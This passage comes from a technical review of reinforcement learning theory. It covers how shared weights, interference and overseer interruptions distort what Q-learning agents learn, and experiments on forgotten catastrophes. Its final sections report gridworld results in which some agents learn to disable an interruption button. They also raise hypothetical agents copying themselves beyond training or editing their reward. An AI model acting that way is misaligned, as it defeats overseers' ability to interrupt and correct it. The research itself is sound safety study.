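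K determines how the push at x changes the logits at x′. It is the neural tangent kernel again, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits at the two prompts. In general, it can turn a push on one token at x into a push on a different token at x′. If only the last layer is trained, however, K is the identity matrix times a number that measures how similar the network's internal activations are on the two prompts. If that number times η is 0.1, the logits at x′ change by −0.07 for "Yes", +0.08 for "No" and −0.01 for "Perhaps".

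Probabilities must add up to 1, so A subtracts the average logit change from each logit change, weighting the average by the model's current probabilities at x′. If these are 0.9 for "Yes", 0.05 for "No" and 0.05 for "Perhaps", the average is about −0.06, and the log-probabilities change by about −0.01, +0.14 and +0.05. The probability of "No" at x′ rises from 5% to 5.7%, though nobody trained the model on that prompt. "Perhaps" also becomes slightly more likely, even though its logit fell, because the logit for "Yes" fell by more.

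If the model stored a separate list of preferences for every prompt, K between different prompts would be zero and so would the whole product, while A and G would be unchanged. State independence therefore fails only because of K. But A affects how visible the failure is. If the model had given "Yes" a probability of 99.9% at x′, the logits would have moved by the same amounts, but the sampled answers would hardly have changed. Many such steps could add up before anyone noticed a change in the model's behavior.

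Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and barely changed the predictions for dissimilar images. After many steps, the network gave "9" a higher probability than other wrong labels when shown a 4. Other pairs that look alike, such as 3 and 5, showed the same pattern.

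When an answer has many tokens, the formula becomes a sum with one term for each token of the training answer. Each term has its own K, which depends on the prompt and the text so far, so the formula can also describe how training on one answer affects other possible answers to the same prompt. In preference training, where developers pair a good answer with a bad one, the formula has two sums with opposite signs. The negative sum can also cause what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect, in which probability moves toward whatever output was already most likely.

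The formula describes a single step. To draw conclusions about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, which is weaker than assuming a constant kernel. They checked this assumption on digits and on language models. Ren (2025) develops the method further in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and acknowledges that the neglected higher-order terms can matter over long runs. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful remained high throughout safety training, so at least one safety-relevant kernel seems to be stable.

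### Interruptions that change the answer

Using the matrix D, we can construct a case where interruption changes what Q-learning learns, even though Q-learning is off-policy. Suppose an agent encounters two states, A and B, and each run ends after one action, so there is no future reward to discount. The action "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 in both states, while "go" gives 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent estimates the value of "stay" correctly, but it uses a single weight to estimate the value of "go" in both states.

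Suppose the agent tries "go" 70 times in A and 30 times in B. The weight with the smallest total squared error is the average reward, 70/100 = 0.7. This is more than 0.5, so the agent goes in both states. If an overseer instead interrupts most attempts to go in A and makes the agent stay, only 10 trials of "go" remain there. The average falls to 10/40 = 0.25, and the agent stays in both states. A table would hold 1 for A and 0 for B in either case.

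| | Trials of "go" in A | Trials of "go" in B | Shared weight | Policy | Table entries for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 70 | 30 | 0.7 | Go in both | 1 and 0 |
| Interruptions in A | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | Stay in both | 1 and 0 |

The learner has made none of the mistakes that the tabular theorems exclude. It recorded the action it carried out, every reward in its data is correct, and its target does not depend on what the overseer does next. If the values were in a table, Theorem 14 of Orseau and Armstrong would guarantee the right result. But with a shared weight, each trial in B lowers the estimate for A, and the interruptions removed the trials that would have raised it again.

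A single weight cannot express "go in A, stay in B", so the agent could never have behaved perfectly, but it could have learned to go in both states. If 70% of its encounters are with A, that policy earns 0.7 on average, while the interrupted agent earns 0.5 once the overseer lets it act. The interruptions have therefore made the agent do worse than the best policy it can express. They have this effect only if they reduce the number of trials in A below the 30 in B.

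Interruptions in the other state can do more damage. Suppose going in B is the dangerous action, and the agent has 40 trials in A and 60 in B. The weight is 0.4, so the agent stays in both. If the overseer blocks most attempts in B, leaving only 10, the weight rises to 40/50 = 0.8 and the agent tries to go in both. Blocking the dangerous action also removes most of the evidence against it. In a table, the 10 remaining trials would be enough to keep the entry for B at 0.

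An agent can distort its own data in the same way without an overseer. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) studies a method that fits values to the states its current policy visits, switches to whichever policy looks best by those values, and repeats. In one example, the agent chooses once between two paths. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, so the right path is better by 2. The approximator assigns one value to both the first state on the left and the last state on the right, and another to the remaining two states.

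If the agent goes right, it learns that the first state on the right is worth 2 and the last is worth 3. The shared values make the start of the left path look worth 3, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns that the first state is worth 0 and the last is worth −1. The start of the right path now looks worth −1, so the agent stays on the left. From any starting policy, the method settles on the worse path. Yet the approximator can fit the visited states perfectly under either policy, and the targets are true total rewards rather than the learner's own estimates. All the errors are in states the agent does not visit. With other placements of the rewards, the method alternates between the two policies forever or settles on whichever it started near.

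### Divergence

The estimates in these examples settle on wrong values, but they may not settle at all when a learner builds its targets from its own estimates. The classic example has two states and one weight, w. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0. Suppose the learner updates its estimate only at the first state.

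The target there is 0 + γ × 2w and the old estimate is w, so the error is (2γ − 1)w. The gradient at the first state is 1, and each update therefore gives

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. A weight that starts at 1 passes 2 after ten updates and reaches about 2,200 after a hundred. The weight grows whenever γ is above one half, and a smaller learning rate only slows the growth.

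The kernel between the two states is 2, so each update raises the second state's estimate by twice as much as the first's. Starting from w = 1, the first estimate is 1 and its target is 1.8. The update raises the estimate by 0.08, but it also raises the target by 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144, so the error grows. In a table, the second entry would stay at its initial value of 2, and the first would converge to 1.8. Both would be wrong because the learner has no data from the second state, but neither would keep growing.

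The example is adapted from one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Their work and Baird's contain the best-known demonstrations of this kind from the 1990s. Achiam and colleagues cite both and argue that the same feedback can arise in deep Q-learning when some state-action pairs are missing from the data.

More data from the second state solves the problem here. Suppose the run ends after the second state, so its target is 0. The error there is −2w and the gradient is 2, so an update changes w by −4αw, compared with +0.8αw for an update at the first state. The weight shrinks on average as long as more than one in six updates is at the second state. An agent that learns from every step of its own runs easily meets this condition, because it visits the two states equally often.

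Interruptions can break the condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues had their agents discard interrupted steps, which is harmless in their tabular setting. For this learner, the weight diverges if an overseer's interruptions cause it to discard more than four in five of its steps in the second state.

Divergence also depends on how the learner solves for its weights. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) compares gradual Q-learning updates with fully refitting the weights each round, using the average effect of the updates in both cases. In its first example, two states have features of 1 and −10, and 99% of the data comes from the first. Refitting multiplies the weight by about −4 each round and diverges, even though the data covers both states. Q-learning with α = 0.1 reaches the correct answer in one step. In the second example, refitting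 converges, but Q-learning diverges because the learning rate is too large for the state's feature. This example has only one state, so interference between states cannot be the cause.

Policy-gradient training that scores the complete response, as in the language-model case above, doesn't build targets from its own estimates, so it lacks this feedback loop. The result still depends on which prompts the developers include, because the prompts share weights.

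### When the guarantees return

Removing the overlap between features cures every failure above that comes from sharing, because it makes the kernel diagonal. A small overlap is also safe. For linear approximators, Achiam and colleagues proved that the average update converges to the correct Q-values if the learning rate is small enough and every pair i satisfies

(1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ,

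where the sum runs over all other pairs j, and ρ is the share of the data from each pair. The right-hand side measures how strongly updates at a pair correct its own estimate, and the left-hand side how strongly all the others disturb it. With γ = 0.9, the disturbances together may be at most 1/19 of the correction, and with γ = 0.99 at most 1/199. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and note that it cannot explain why linear methods often work in practice. A learner that meets it also generalizes very little, which defeats much of the purpose of using an approximator.

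Greater capacity fixes the "go" example. With separate weights for A and B, the fitted values are 1 and 0 in any mixture of data that includes both. But more capacity would not help in the example with w and 2w, where setting w = 0 already gives the correct values. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge in general even when the weights can express the correct Q-function. This holds even with only two weights. However, St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Xu and Gu that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy if the network is wide enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

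Coverage of all states, by contrast, can stop the growth of w, but it can't prevent the errors in the "go" example, where the data covered both states and the outcome still depended on their proportions. Even together, capacity and coverage are not always enough. Baird's example has one more weight than it has states, so it can express any set of values, and it updates every state equally often, but the weights still diverge.

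What many of these cases lack is a guarantee about the intermediate targets. A learner reaches the correct values through a series of targets, each computed from its previous estimates, and the weights may be unable to express some of them. The standard condition that rules this out is linear Bellman completeness. Chaudhry and Ren, in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Sham Kakade, define it for runs of fixed length. In the discounted setting, write φ(s, a) for the list of features of a pair, so that its estimated value is w · φ(s, a). The features are complete if they can express the correct Q-values and if, for every list of weights w, there is another list w⁺ such that

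w⁺ · φ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max w · φ(s′, a′) ]

for every state s and action a. In other words, whatever the current estimates are, the weights can express the next targets exactly.

A table always satisfies this condition. The example with w and 2w fails it because the targets are 1.8w for the first state and 0 for the second, and no single weight gives both unless w is 0. The robot's two yards share a weight but still satisfy the condition. The target is 1 + 0.9w in the east and 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8w in the west. The west target is 0.8 times the east target, so w⁺ = 1 + 0.9w gives both. Updates in either yard move w toward 10, and the proportion of visits to each yard affects only how fast w approaches it.

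That would change if a broken step in the east yard lowered the average reward there to 0.7. The correct values would then be 7 in the east and 8 in the west, which no single weight can express. With equal numbers of updates in each yard, w would settle at about 8.2. If interruptions reduced the east yard's share to one update in ten, w would rise to about 9.6, further from the correct value of 7. Whether interruptions matter therefore depends on the cause of the slip, which the learner may not know.

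Completeness helps because it makes the error at every pair a linear function of the features, namely (w⁺ − w) · φ(s, a). If the data includes enough different feature lists to determine all the weights, the best fit to the targets is w⁺, which is correct in unvisited states as well. Refitting then has the same effect as updating every entry of a table exactly, so the largest error shrinks by a factor of γ each round. Chaudhry and Ren call the underlying property data reuse, because data gathered under one policy can be used to evaluate any other. As with a table, interruptions can change the mixture of data without changing the result, provided the data still determines every weight. This takes less exploration than a table requires, and in the example of the two yards, visits to one of them are enough.

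The guarantee covers learners that refit completely, or nearly so, before they compute new targets, but not updates that change the targets at every step. Baird's example diverges under such updates even though it is complete, since its weights can express any values. Deep Q-networks are closer to refitting because they usually hold their targets fixed for a while.

Completeness is also hard to obtain. Adding features to an approximator can only help it express the correct values, but it can destroy completeness, because the new estimates it allows produce new targets that the features may not be able to express. The main alternative, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is data that covers the states a good policy visits. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, remark that readers used to other kinds of machine learning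 may be surprised that being able to express the right answer is often not enough to learn it.

Kakade's lecture describes an experiment suggesting that the problem occurs in practice. The researchers took features from a network trained to evaluate a policy for a simulated two-legged walker, so the features could express that policy's values at least approximately. They then estimated the values again by repeated refitting. With a million samples from the policy itself, the estimates were fairly accurate. When the researchers added data from random behavior to those million samples, the errors grew substantially. Interruptions also add data from a policy other than the agent's own.

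## Measurements of interference in trained agents

In a trained network, the kernel between two different states is rarely exactly zero, but a proof that needs independence might still hold approximately if the kernel is small enough. Theory alone gives little guidance about its size in practice. St-Arnaud and colleagues tested their kernel formula on a small deterministic grid world, where it adapted to shifts in the training data. For larger agents, researchers have mostly had to run updates and see what else changed. States can look more or less independent depending on whether one measures values, actions, or what the agent retains after a long time in other states.

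### Back to the first room

Liu and colleagues designed their two-room task, in which a DQN forgot the first room while training in the second, to be hard. The best routes in the two rooms are opposite, so a network that carries over what it learned about a position will be wrong nearly everywhere. The linear learner that kept its performance used tile coding, which lays overlapping grids over the rooms and gives each tile its own weight. No tile covered both rooms, so the kernel between them was zero.

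In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, Liu, White and colleagues (2020) trained agents for 10,000 steps in the first room, then for 70,000 steps in the second, and then returned them to the first. The first 10,000 steps were enough to learn a nearly optimal route, and the tile-coding agent had lost none of that learning when it returned. A DQN trained with the Adam optimizer relearned the first room more slowly than it had learned it from scratch, and one trained with RMSProp, another common optimizer, did not recover the best policy. Training in the second room had therefore left the networks worse placed to learn the first room than they had been with random weights.

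Weak interference can cause forgetting on this scale, so a network can come close to local updating and still lack persistence. If each update in the second room moves an estimate in the first by only 0.001, always in the same direction, 10,000 updates move it by 10.

### Measuring the damage

The kernel shows how far an update spreads, but not whether it helps or harms. To count only the harm, Liu and colleagues took a sample of stored transitions and calculated the squared error of each one before and after an update. They counted any rise in the average as interference, and a fall as zero. They then averaged over each stretch of training in which the agent's policy stayed fixed, and scored the agent by the worst 10% of these stretches, since a few bad ones can undo a lot of learning.

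In the warehouse robot example, the slip in the east yard lowered the west yard's estimate from 8 to 5.6. Deep Q-networks usually compute their targets from an older copy of the weights, called a target network. With a target network, the west yard's target stays at 8 and the squared error rises from 0 to 2.4² = 5.76. Without one, the target also falls, to 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.84, and the squared error rises only to about 0.06. The estimate is equally wrong in both cases, but this measure shows much less interference without a target network.

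Liu and colleagues trained 360 agents with target networks and 360 without on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-pole) and swinging up a two-link arm. Among agents with target networks, those with more interference tended to fall further below their own earlier best performance. Many of the agents without target networks were too unstable for a useful comparison. Interference was higher with wider layers and lower with target networks.

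The 2020 results were different. The researchers estimated how much performance an agent actually lost in an update by running the policy many times before and after. Network width made little difference, and target networks reduced interference in the two rooms but increased it in Cart-pole. The two papers also used slightly different learning algorithms, so neither supports a general rule about which networks interfere least. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not carefully controlled for exploration or the mixture of stored data, which can also affect performance.

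The 2020 paper also located the damage within the network. On Cart-pole, the researchers updated the last layer and the inner layers separately and recorded the average loss of performance in the worst 10% of updates:

| Agent | Updates to inner layers | Updates to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.05 | 18.23 |
| Smaller learning rate in the last layer | 3.83 | 14.05 |
| Sparse features | 3.48 | 5.09 |

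For comparison, the standard agent's overall performance was about 84. The last layer's part of the kernel is the inner product of the features that the inner layers compute for the two states. If most features are active in most states, this inner product is large for almost any pair. Sparse features overlap less because only a few are active at a time. When the researchers repeated the comparison with an error-based measure that takes less computation, the last layer still did more damage in the standard agent (1.02 against 0.22), but slightly less in the agent with sparse features (0.08 against 0.12).

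### Update rank

Clare Lyle and colleagues, in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely a network resembles a table. They sampled transitions from an agent's experience. For each one, they made one training step, recorded how the agent's output changed at every sampled state, and restored the old weights. The results form a square matrix with one row per update and one column per state.

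Suppose the warehouse robot slips once in each yard, starting from the correct values both times. The slip in the east changes the two estimates by −3 and −2.4, and the slip in the west changes them by −2.32 and −1.86. If each slip's changes form a row of a matrix, the second row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1 and the estimates move in the same proportion whichever yard the robot learns from. With a table, the rows would be (−3, 0) and (0, −2.9), which are independent, so the rank would be 2. The update rank is an approximate version of the rank. It counts the singular values that are at least a tenth of the largest, where each singular value is the strength of one of the matrix's independent directions of change.

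Lyle and colleagues first applied this measure to DQN and to C51, a related algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of future reward, on several Atari games. The rank of the matrices was low at first but rose considerably within about five million frames, which is early in a run. In games with frequent rewards, the matrices came to resemble those of a tabular learner, and the trained networks generalized less between states than networks with random weights. For agents that received no reward, the rank stayed low throughout.

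Their explanation is that temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning, which build targets from the learner's own estimates, learn local differences first. In a table, an error that is the same in every state shrinks at a rate of 1 − γ, because the target contains most of the same error. An error that flips sign from each state to the next shrinks at a rate of 1 + γ. With γ = 0.99, these rates are 0.01 and 1.99, so the alternating error shrinks 199 times as fast. A network trained on such targets must therefore learn to tell neighboring states apart before it gets the overall level of its estimates right, which encourages it to treat those states separately. If the targets are observed total rewards, both errors shrink at the same rate.

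The comparison with policy gradients used ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on ten levels of each game. Lyle and colleagues tested two methods, PPO and DAAC, that train a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). The two networks share most of their weights in PPO and none in DAAC. Early in training, DAAC's critic, which learns only from temporal differences, had a markedly higher update rank than the actors in every game. This gap often lasted throughout training, but in some games the actors later overtook the critic.

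Part of this gap may come from the measure. A critic's entries are changes in value, which can be positive or negative, but an actor's are the sizes of changes in its action probabilities, which cannot be negative. Dropping signs can lower the rank. For example, the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) are independent, but they become identical without the minus sign. Comparing the two kinds of actor avoids this problem. In several games, DAAC's actor had a significantly lower rank early in training than PPO's, whose shared weights also learn from temporal differences. This is better evidence that the targets are responsible.

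A learner can also have a high update rank without the independence the proofs need. Suppose there are five states, and each update moves the other four half as much as the state it visits. The singular values are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, all above the cutoff of 0.3, so the update rank is 5, the same as for a table. But if the agent visits all five states equally often, the side effects on each state add up to twice the direct correction. With γ = 0.99, the convergence condition of Achiam and colleagues allows side effects of at most 1/199 of the direct correction. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the learner might still converge, but its update rank would not be a reason to expect it to.

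Rank also depends on which states are sampled. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the effective rank of the kernel in agents that faced a sequence of tasks. In a grid world where the tasks alternated between a smaller and a larger room, the rank alternated too, regardless of the learning method, because a random walk encountered fewer distinct views in the larger room. Rank can therefore change because the sampled states differ, even when the network generalizes in the same way.

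### Policy churn

Even if a network's values behave somewhat like table entries, the action it ranks highest may still change in many states after one update. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happened in two deep Q-learning agents playing 15 Atari games. A single update on 32 stored transitions changed the highest-ranked action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At roughly 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its top action a million times in the average state. Changing the action in 10% of states took about one update, but when Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many it would take, the median guess was 1,000.

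This is compatible with a high update rank because a greedy choice depends on the gap between two values, which may be much smaller than the values themselves. The warehouse robot's estimates are 9 for going out and 8.7 for sorting, so a side effect of just over 0.3 on either estimate can reverse its decision. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a learning rule that widens such gaps.

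They also tested several other explanations. Churn persisted when they trained the agent on a fixed distribution of data or replaced its targets with complete observed rewards. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network to make the learner linear. In a toy game small enough for a table, function approximation was the factor most closely associated with churn. These findings need not contradict the Cart-pole result, in which updates to the last, linear layer did the most damage, because that experiment measured lost performance in the worst updates, while churn includes every change of action, harmful or not.

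Most of these changes seem harmless. Late in training, performance had stopped changing even though the action still changed in about 5% of states per update. In many states of a video game, several actions are equally good, or nothing the player does matters. But a safety argument usually concerns particular states where the action matters a great deal, and an average over all states gives little information about those.

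Churn also makes an agent explore. In many games, DoubleDQN learned well even when researchers switched off its random actions after the first 2% of training, because its greedy policy changed so often that it still tried many different actions. Performance often collapsed when they removed both the random actions and the churn. Turning off random exploration is therefore not enough to confine a deep Q-learner to a settled set of actions, which is a concern if some of the actions it might try are dangerous.

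### From game agents to language models

These measurements suggest that tabular arguments describe value-based game agents better than systems trained by policy gradients, such as most language models. Even for game agents, the arguments are only roughly accurate, as the two rooms and policy churn show. For language models, the conclusion is inferred from much smaller systems. The DoubleDQN agent had 1.7 million weights, and the policies in Lyle and colleagues' comparison learned simple video games from scratch. A language model starts reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from earlier training, which might help it tell situations apart or might give it more general habits that an update could shift.

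Later work supports at least part of the inference. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) defined churn as the change in a network's output at states outside the training batch, and found it in both PPO and value-based agents. PPO is designed to limit how much the policy changes. It stops rewarding a change once an action's new probability differs from its old one by more than a set ratio. But this check covers only the states in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that the same update can push the policy past the limit in other states, including those it has just trained on. On simulated robots, churn increased when they made PPO's networks up to 16 times wider or deeper.

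The most direct evidence comes from language models trained to solve mathematics problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Computing the kernel at this size takes an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers measured its effects instead. Before training, each model wrote four solutions to every training problem. During training, the researchers tracked how updates changed the probabilities of the solutions to problems outside the current batch.

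The changes grew during training, and correct solutions to other problems became less likely. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was getting worse at distinguishing between problems. If they are right, training increased interference in these models, whereas it made the Atari agents' updates more table-like. But the size of the changes alone cannot confirm this interpretation, because the kernel between two problems also grows if their gradients become longer without becoming more alike.

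The falling probabilities are also ambiguous. Over a whole run, the model also trains on the tracked problems, so it may have come to prefer a different correct solution. Results on four separate sets of test problems avoid this difficulty. The share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt rose throughout training, but the share that it solved at least once in 256 attempts began to fall, and after about 300 steps was below the untrained model's level. Across the test sets, this decline correlated strongly with measured interference. The model had not trained on any of these problems, so the losses must have come through the shared weights.

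## Experiments on forgotten catastrophes and on interruptions

A tabular learner that has experienced a disaster keeps a low value for the action that caused it, however long it trains on other states. But a network may lose that low value, as the DQN in the two-room experiment did after the researchers moved it to a new room. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent could cause the same forgetting itself by becoming good enough to stop having accidents.

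### The hill and the pole

Their first test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is a single number, the player's position between 0 and 1. Each run starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. At every step the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to its position. A player that moves past either end falls, which ends the run and all further reward. The solution is to pick a point short of the right edge, move right when below it, and move left when above it. A player that turned back at 0.9 would almost never fall and would still earn about 0.9 per step.

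A DQN quickly found a nearly optimal rule of this kind. As training continued, it alternated between that rule and always moving right, which leads over the edge from every starting point. In all runs, the number of falls per step settled at a constant value and did not decline.

The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step it does so. The run ends if the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. A perfect policy would never fail, but a DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, again at a constant rate.

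Lipton and colleagues explain this as a cycle. While the agent fails often, its data contains many failures and it learns a safe policy. The safe policy then produces data with hardly any failures. Training on that data erases what the network had learned about failures, and the agent begins to fail again.

Storing more data slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. Suppose an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and then not at all. If it trains only on its latest 10,000 steps, the last fall soon drops out of the data. If it keeps everything, falls make up 1% of the data at first and about 0.01% after another million steps. At that point, a batch of 32 contains a fall about once in 300 updates.

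On the hill, the error also has a predictable direction. In data from safe runs, higher positions always bring higher rewards, so a network that extends this trend will assign the highest value to the edge. The paper's 2018 revision gives the example of a robot barber that gets better feedback for a closer shave. Everything it learns from good shaves favors pressing harder, but pressing slightly harder than in the best shave causes an injury.

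If missing data were the whole problem, replaying failures more often than other experience should have helped, but when they tried this, it did not improve on the ordinary DQN. They also did not run a tabular learner on the hill for comparison. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the disasters recur than they do about why.

### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the danger model. Whenever a run ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states on a danger list and the earlier ones on a safe list. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. After every step, the danger model trains on a batch drawn half from each list. Its output d(s) estimates the probability that s is a danger state, and the Q-learning target becomes

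r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′),

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, the fear radius was 5 and λ was 40. A step into a state that the danger model rated at 0.5 therefore cost 20, while the reward for a step was never more than 1.

The method restores persistence by storing disasters outside the Q-network, in a danger list that keeps its entries however rarely the agent now fails. Replaying failures did that too. According to Lipton and colleagues, the difference is the danger zone, which penalizes the agent several steps before the edge, in states it can visit and leave without falling.

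On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the results varied at first. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the danger model gave high ratings to exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave ratings between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent more gradually. Here, spreading some of the penalty to neighboring states seems to have helped.

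Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20 and ran into the opposite problem. Early in training, no Cart-Pole run lasted 20 steps, so every state the agent visited was labeled dangerous. The danger model came to rate all states as dangerous, and training diverged. The labeling rule partly explains this, since a table would also have marked every state visited so far. But a network can extend the rating to states the agent has not reached, including those it would see only after learning to balance the pole. Lipton and colleagues solved the problem by raising λ gradually from zero over the first million steps.

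The 2018 version adds three Atari games and counts each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN in all three, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. Intrinsic fear only subtracts a penalty for danger, so an agent will still take the risk if the reward is large enough.

A penalty can also make an agent too cautious, and the 2018 version bounds how much reward the agent can lose this way. Suppose the best policy for the original task spends a share p of its time in the danger zone. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward per step by at most λp. The best policy for the penalized task scores at least as well as the original policy once penalties are counted, and its true reward is no lower than its penalized score. Its true reward is therefore at most λp per step below the original policy's. With λ = 40, the loss is at most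 0.04 when p is 0.1%. When p is 2.5% or more, the bound is at least 1, the largest possible reward, so the bound is uninformative.

This assumes a perfect danger model. For a learned one, Lipton and colleagues add an error term that shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. If the model has a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 100, the bound on its average error falls below 1 only after more than 320,000 examples. The bound also applies to the states that the previous policy visited, and a further term grows as the new policy moves away from them. More importantly, both results compare optimal policies, so they do not show that a Q-network will find or keep the optimal policy for the penalized task.

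### Does wrong generalization correct itself?

*The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) criticizes a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. One problem Byrnes discusses is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent but its learned values depart from the reward in unfamiliar situations.

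When a reader suggested that he had given this problem too little weight, Byrnes replied in the comments that it usually corrects itself. If an unfamiliar action looks good because of a wrong generalization, the agent takes it, receives the actual reward and updates its values. He made two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as the agent editing the reward function or copying itself, because an update afterwards comes too late, according to the post. The second is an error that keeps the agent away from a state, because the agent then never gets the evidence against it.

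Because of the second exception, an agent corrects estimates that are too high more reliably than estimates that are too low. After the slip in the east yard, the warehouse robot's estimate for the west yard was too low. If that kept the robot out of the west yard, it would never find out there that the estimate was wrong. An estimate that is too high leads the agent to enter the state and correct the estimate from experience, but if the state is dangerous, the agent learns of the error by having an accident.

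Neither exception covers the DQN on the hill, because its falls are reversible (a new run begins after each one) and it keeps returning to the edge. Each fall corrects its estimates, as Byrnes's argument predicts, but training on safe data later undoes the correction, so the number of falls grows in proportion to the length of training. His argument therefore also requires that what the agent learns from a mistake survive what it learns in other states.

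Byrnes had much more capable agents in mind, and in the same discussion he warned against drawing conclusions about them from algorithms that work poorly. An agent that can plan, or consult a record of its past, might remember the edge even if its value estimates no longer reflected it. Results from a network with 128 hidden units are weak evidence about such an agent. Lipton and colleagues argue that the cycle comes from the change in the data, so it does not depend on the architecture of an ordinary feedforward network, but their toy experiments used only this one small design.

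*More examples of goal misgeneralization* gives a different reason to be less hopeful about continual learning. Whenever an agent acts, one can treat all its earlier experience as training and the new situation as a test. If the agent generalizes wrongly, its action may prevent further correction, for instance by starting a copy of itself on a server where no one trains it. In the post's example, an agent in a grid world becomes good at chopping down trees before it learns that the forest needs time to regrow, and continued training doesn't save the trees.

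This is Byrnes's exception for irreversible actions, and the disagreement is mostly about how often it applies. Lipton's experiments can't settle that, because the agent started over after every disaster.

### The off switch and the whisky

With interruptions, the data also changes during training, but here the overseer causes the change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two deep agents on a task with an off switch. The agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption that holds the agent in place until the run ends after 100 steps, for a total of −100. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruptions. It loses only a few points on the detour and avoids an average loss of more than 60, so an agent that maximizes total reward will press the button.

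The A2C agent, which learns by policy gradients with the help of value estimates, pressed the button. The Rainbow agent, a refined version of DQN, ignored the interruptions, as the theorems for Q-learning predict.

Rainbow's result depended on recording the action carried out, as the theorems require. On the interruption tile, the agent chose "left" and the interruption replaced this with "up", which kept the agent in place. The researchers had to modify Rainbow so that it recorded "up".

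In another task, the agent can drink whisky, worth 5 points, on its way to a gold coin worth 50. After drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky. Q-learning estimates what the agent would earn if it could follow the best policy, so the estimate includes the 5 points but not the loss from acting at random. When the researchers replaced the Q-learning rule with Sarsa's in the same agent, it avoided the whisky. Rainbow also learned to avoid it when its learning targets included the rewards from three actual steps instead of one. Both versions still used a neural network, so the change in behavior came from the target.

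Langlois and Everitt ran tabular learners on slightly modified versions of both tasks. They made the whisky grid smaller, for example, and biased the drunken moves away from the goal. Their evolution strategy also used a table, with a separate list of action preferences for each state. The two papers together give this comparison:

| Learner | Storage | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Source |
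|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Table | No | Yes | Langlois and Everitt |
| Q-learning (Rainbow) | Network | No | Yes | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| Safe version of Sarsa | Table | No | Yes | Langlois and Everitt |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Table | Yes | No | Langlois and Everitt |
| Ordinary Sarsa (Rainbow) | Network | Not reported | No | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| Evolution strategy | Table | Yes | No | Langlois and Everitt |
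| A2C | Network | Yes | Not applicable | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |

Each rule tested with both a table and a network behaved the same way in both cases. The algorithm's objective therefore explains these results without reference to shared weights. The results include no tabular version of A2C, but the tabular evolution strategy also pressed the button, so pressing it doesn't require a network.

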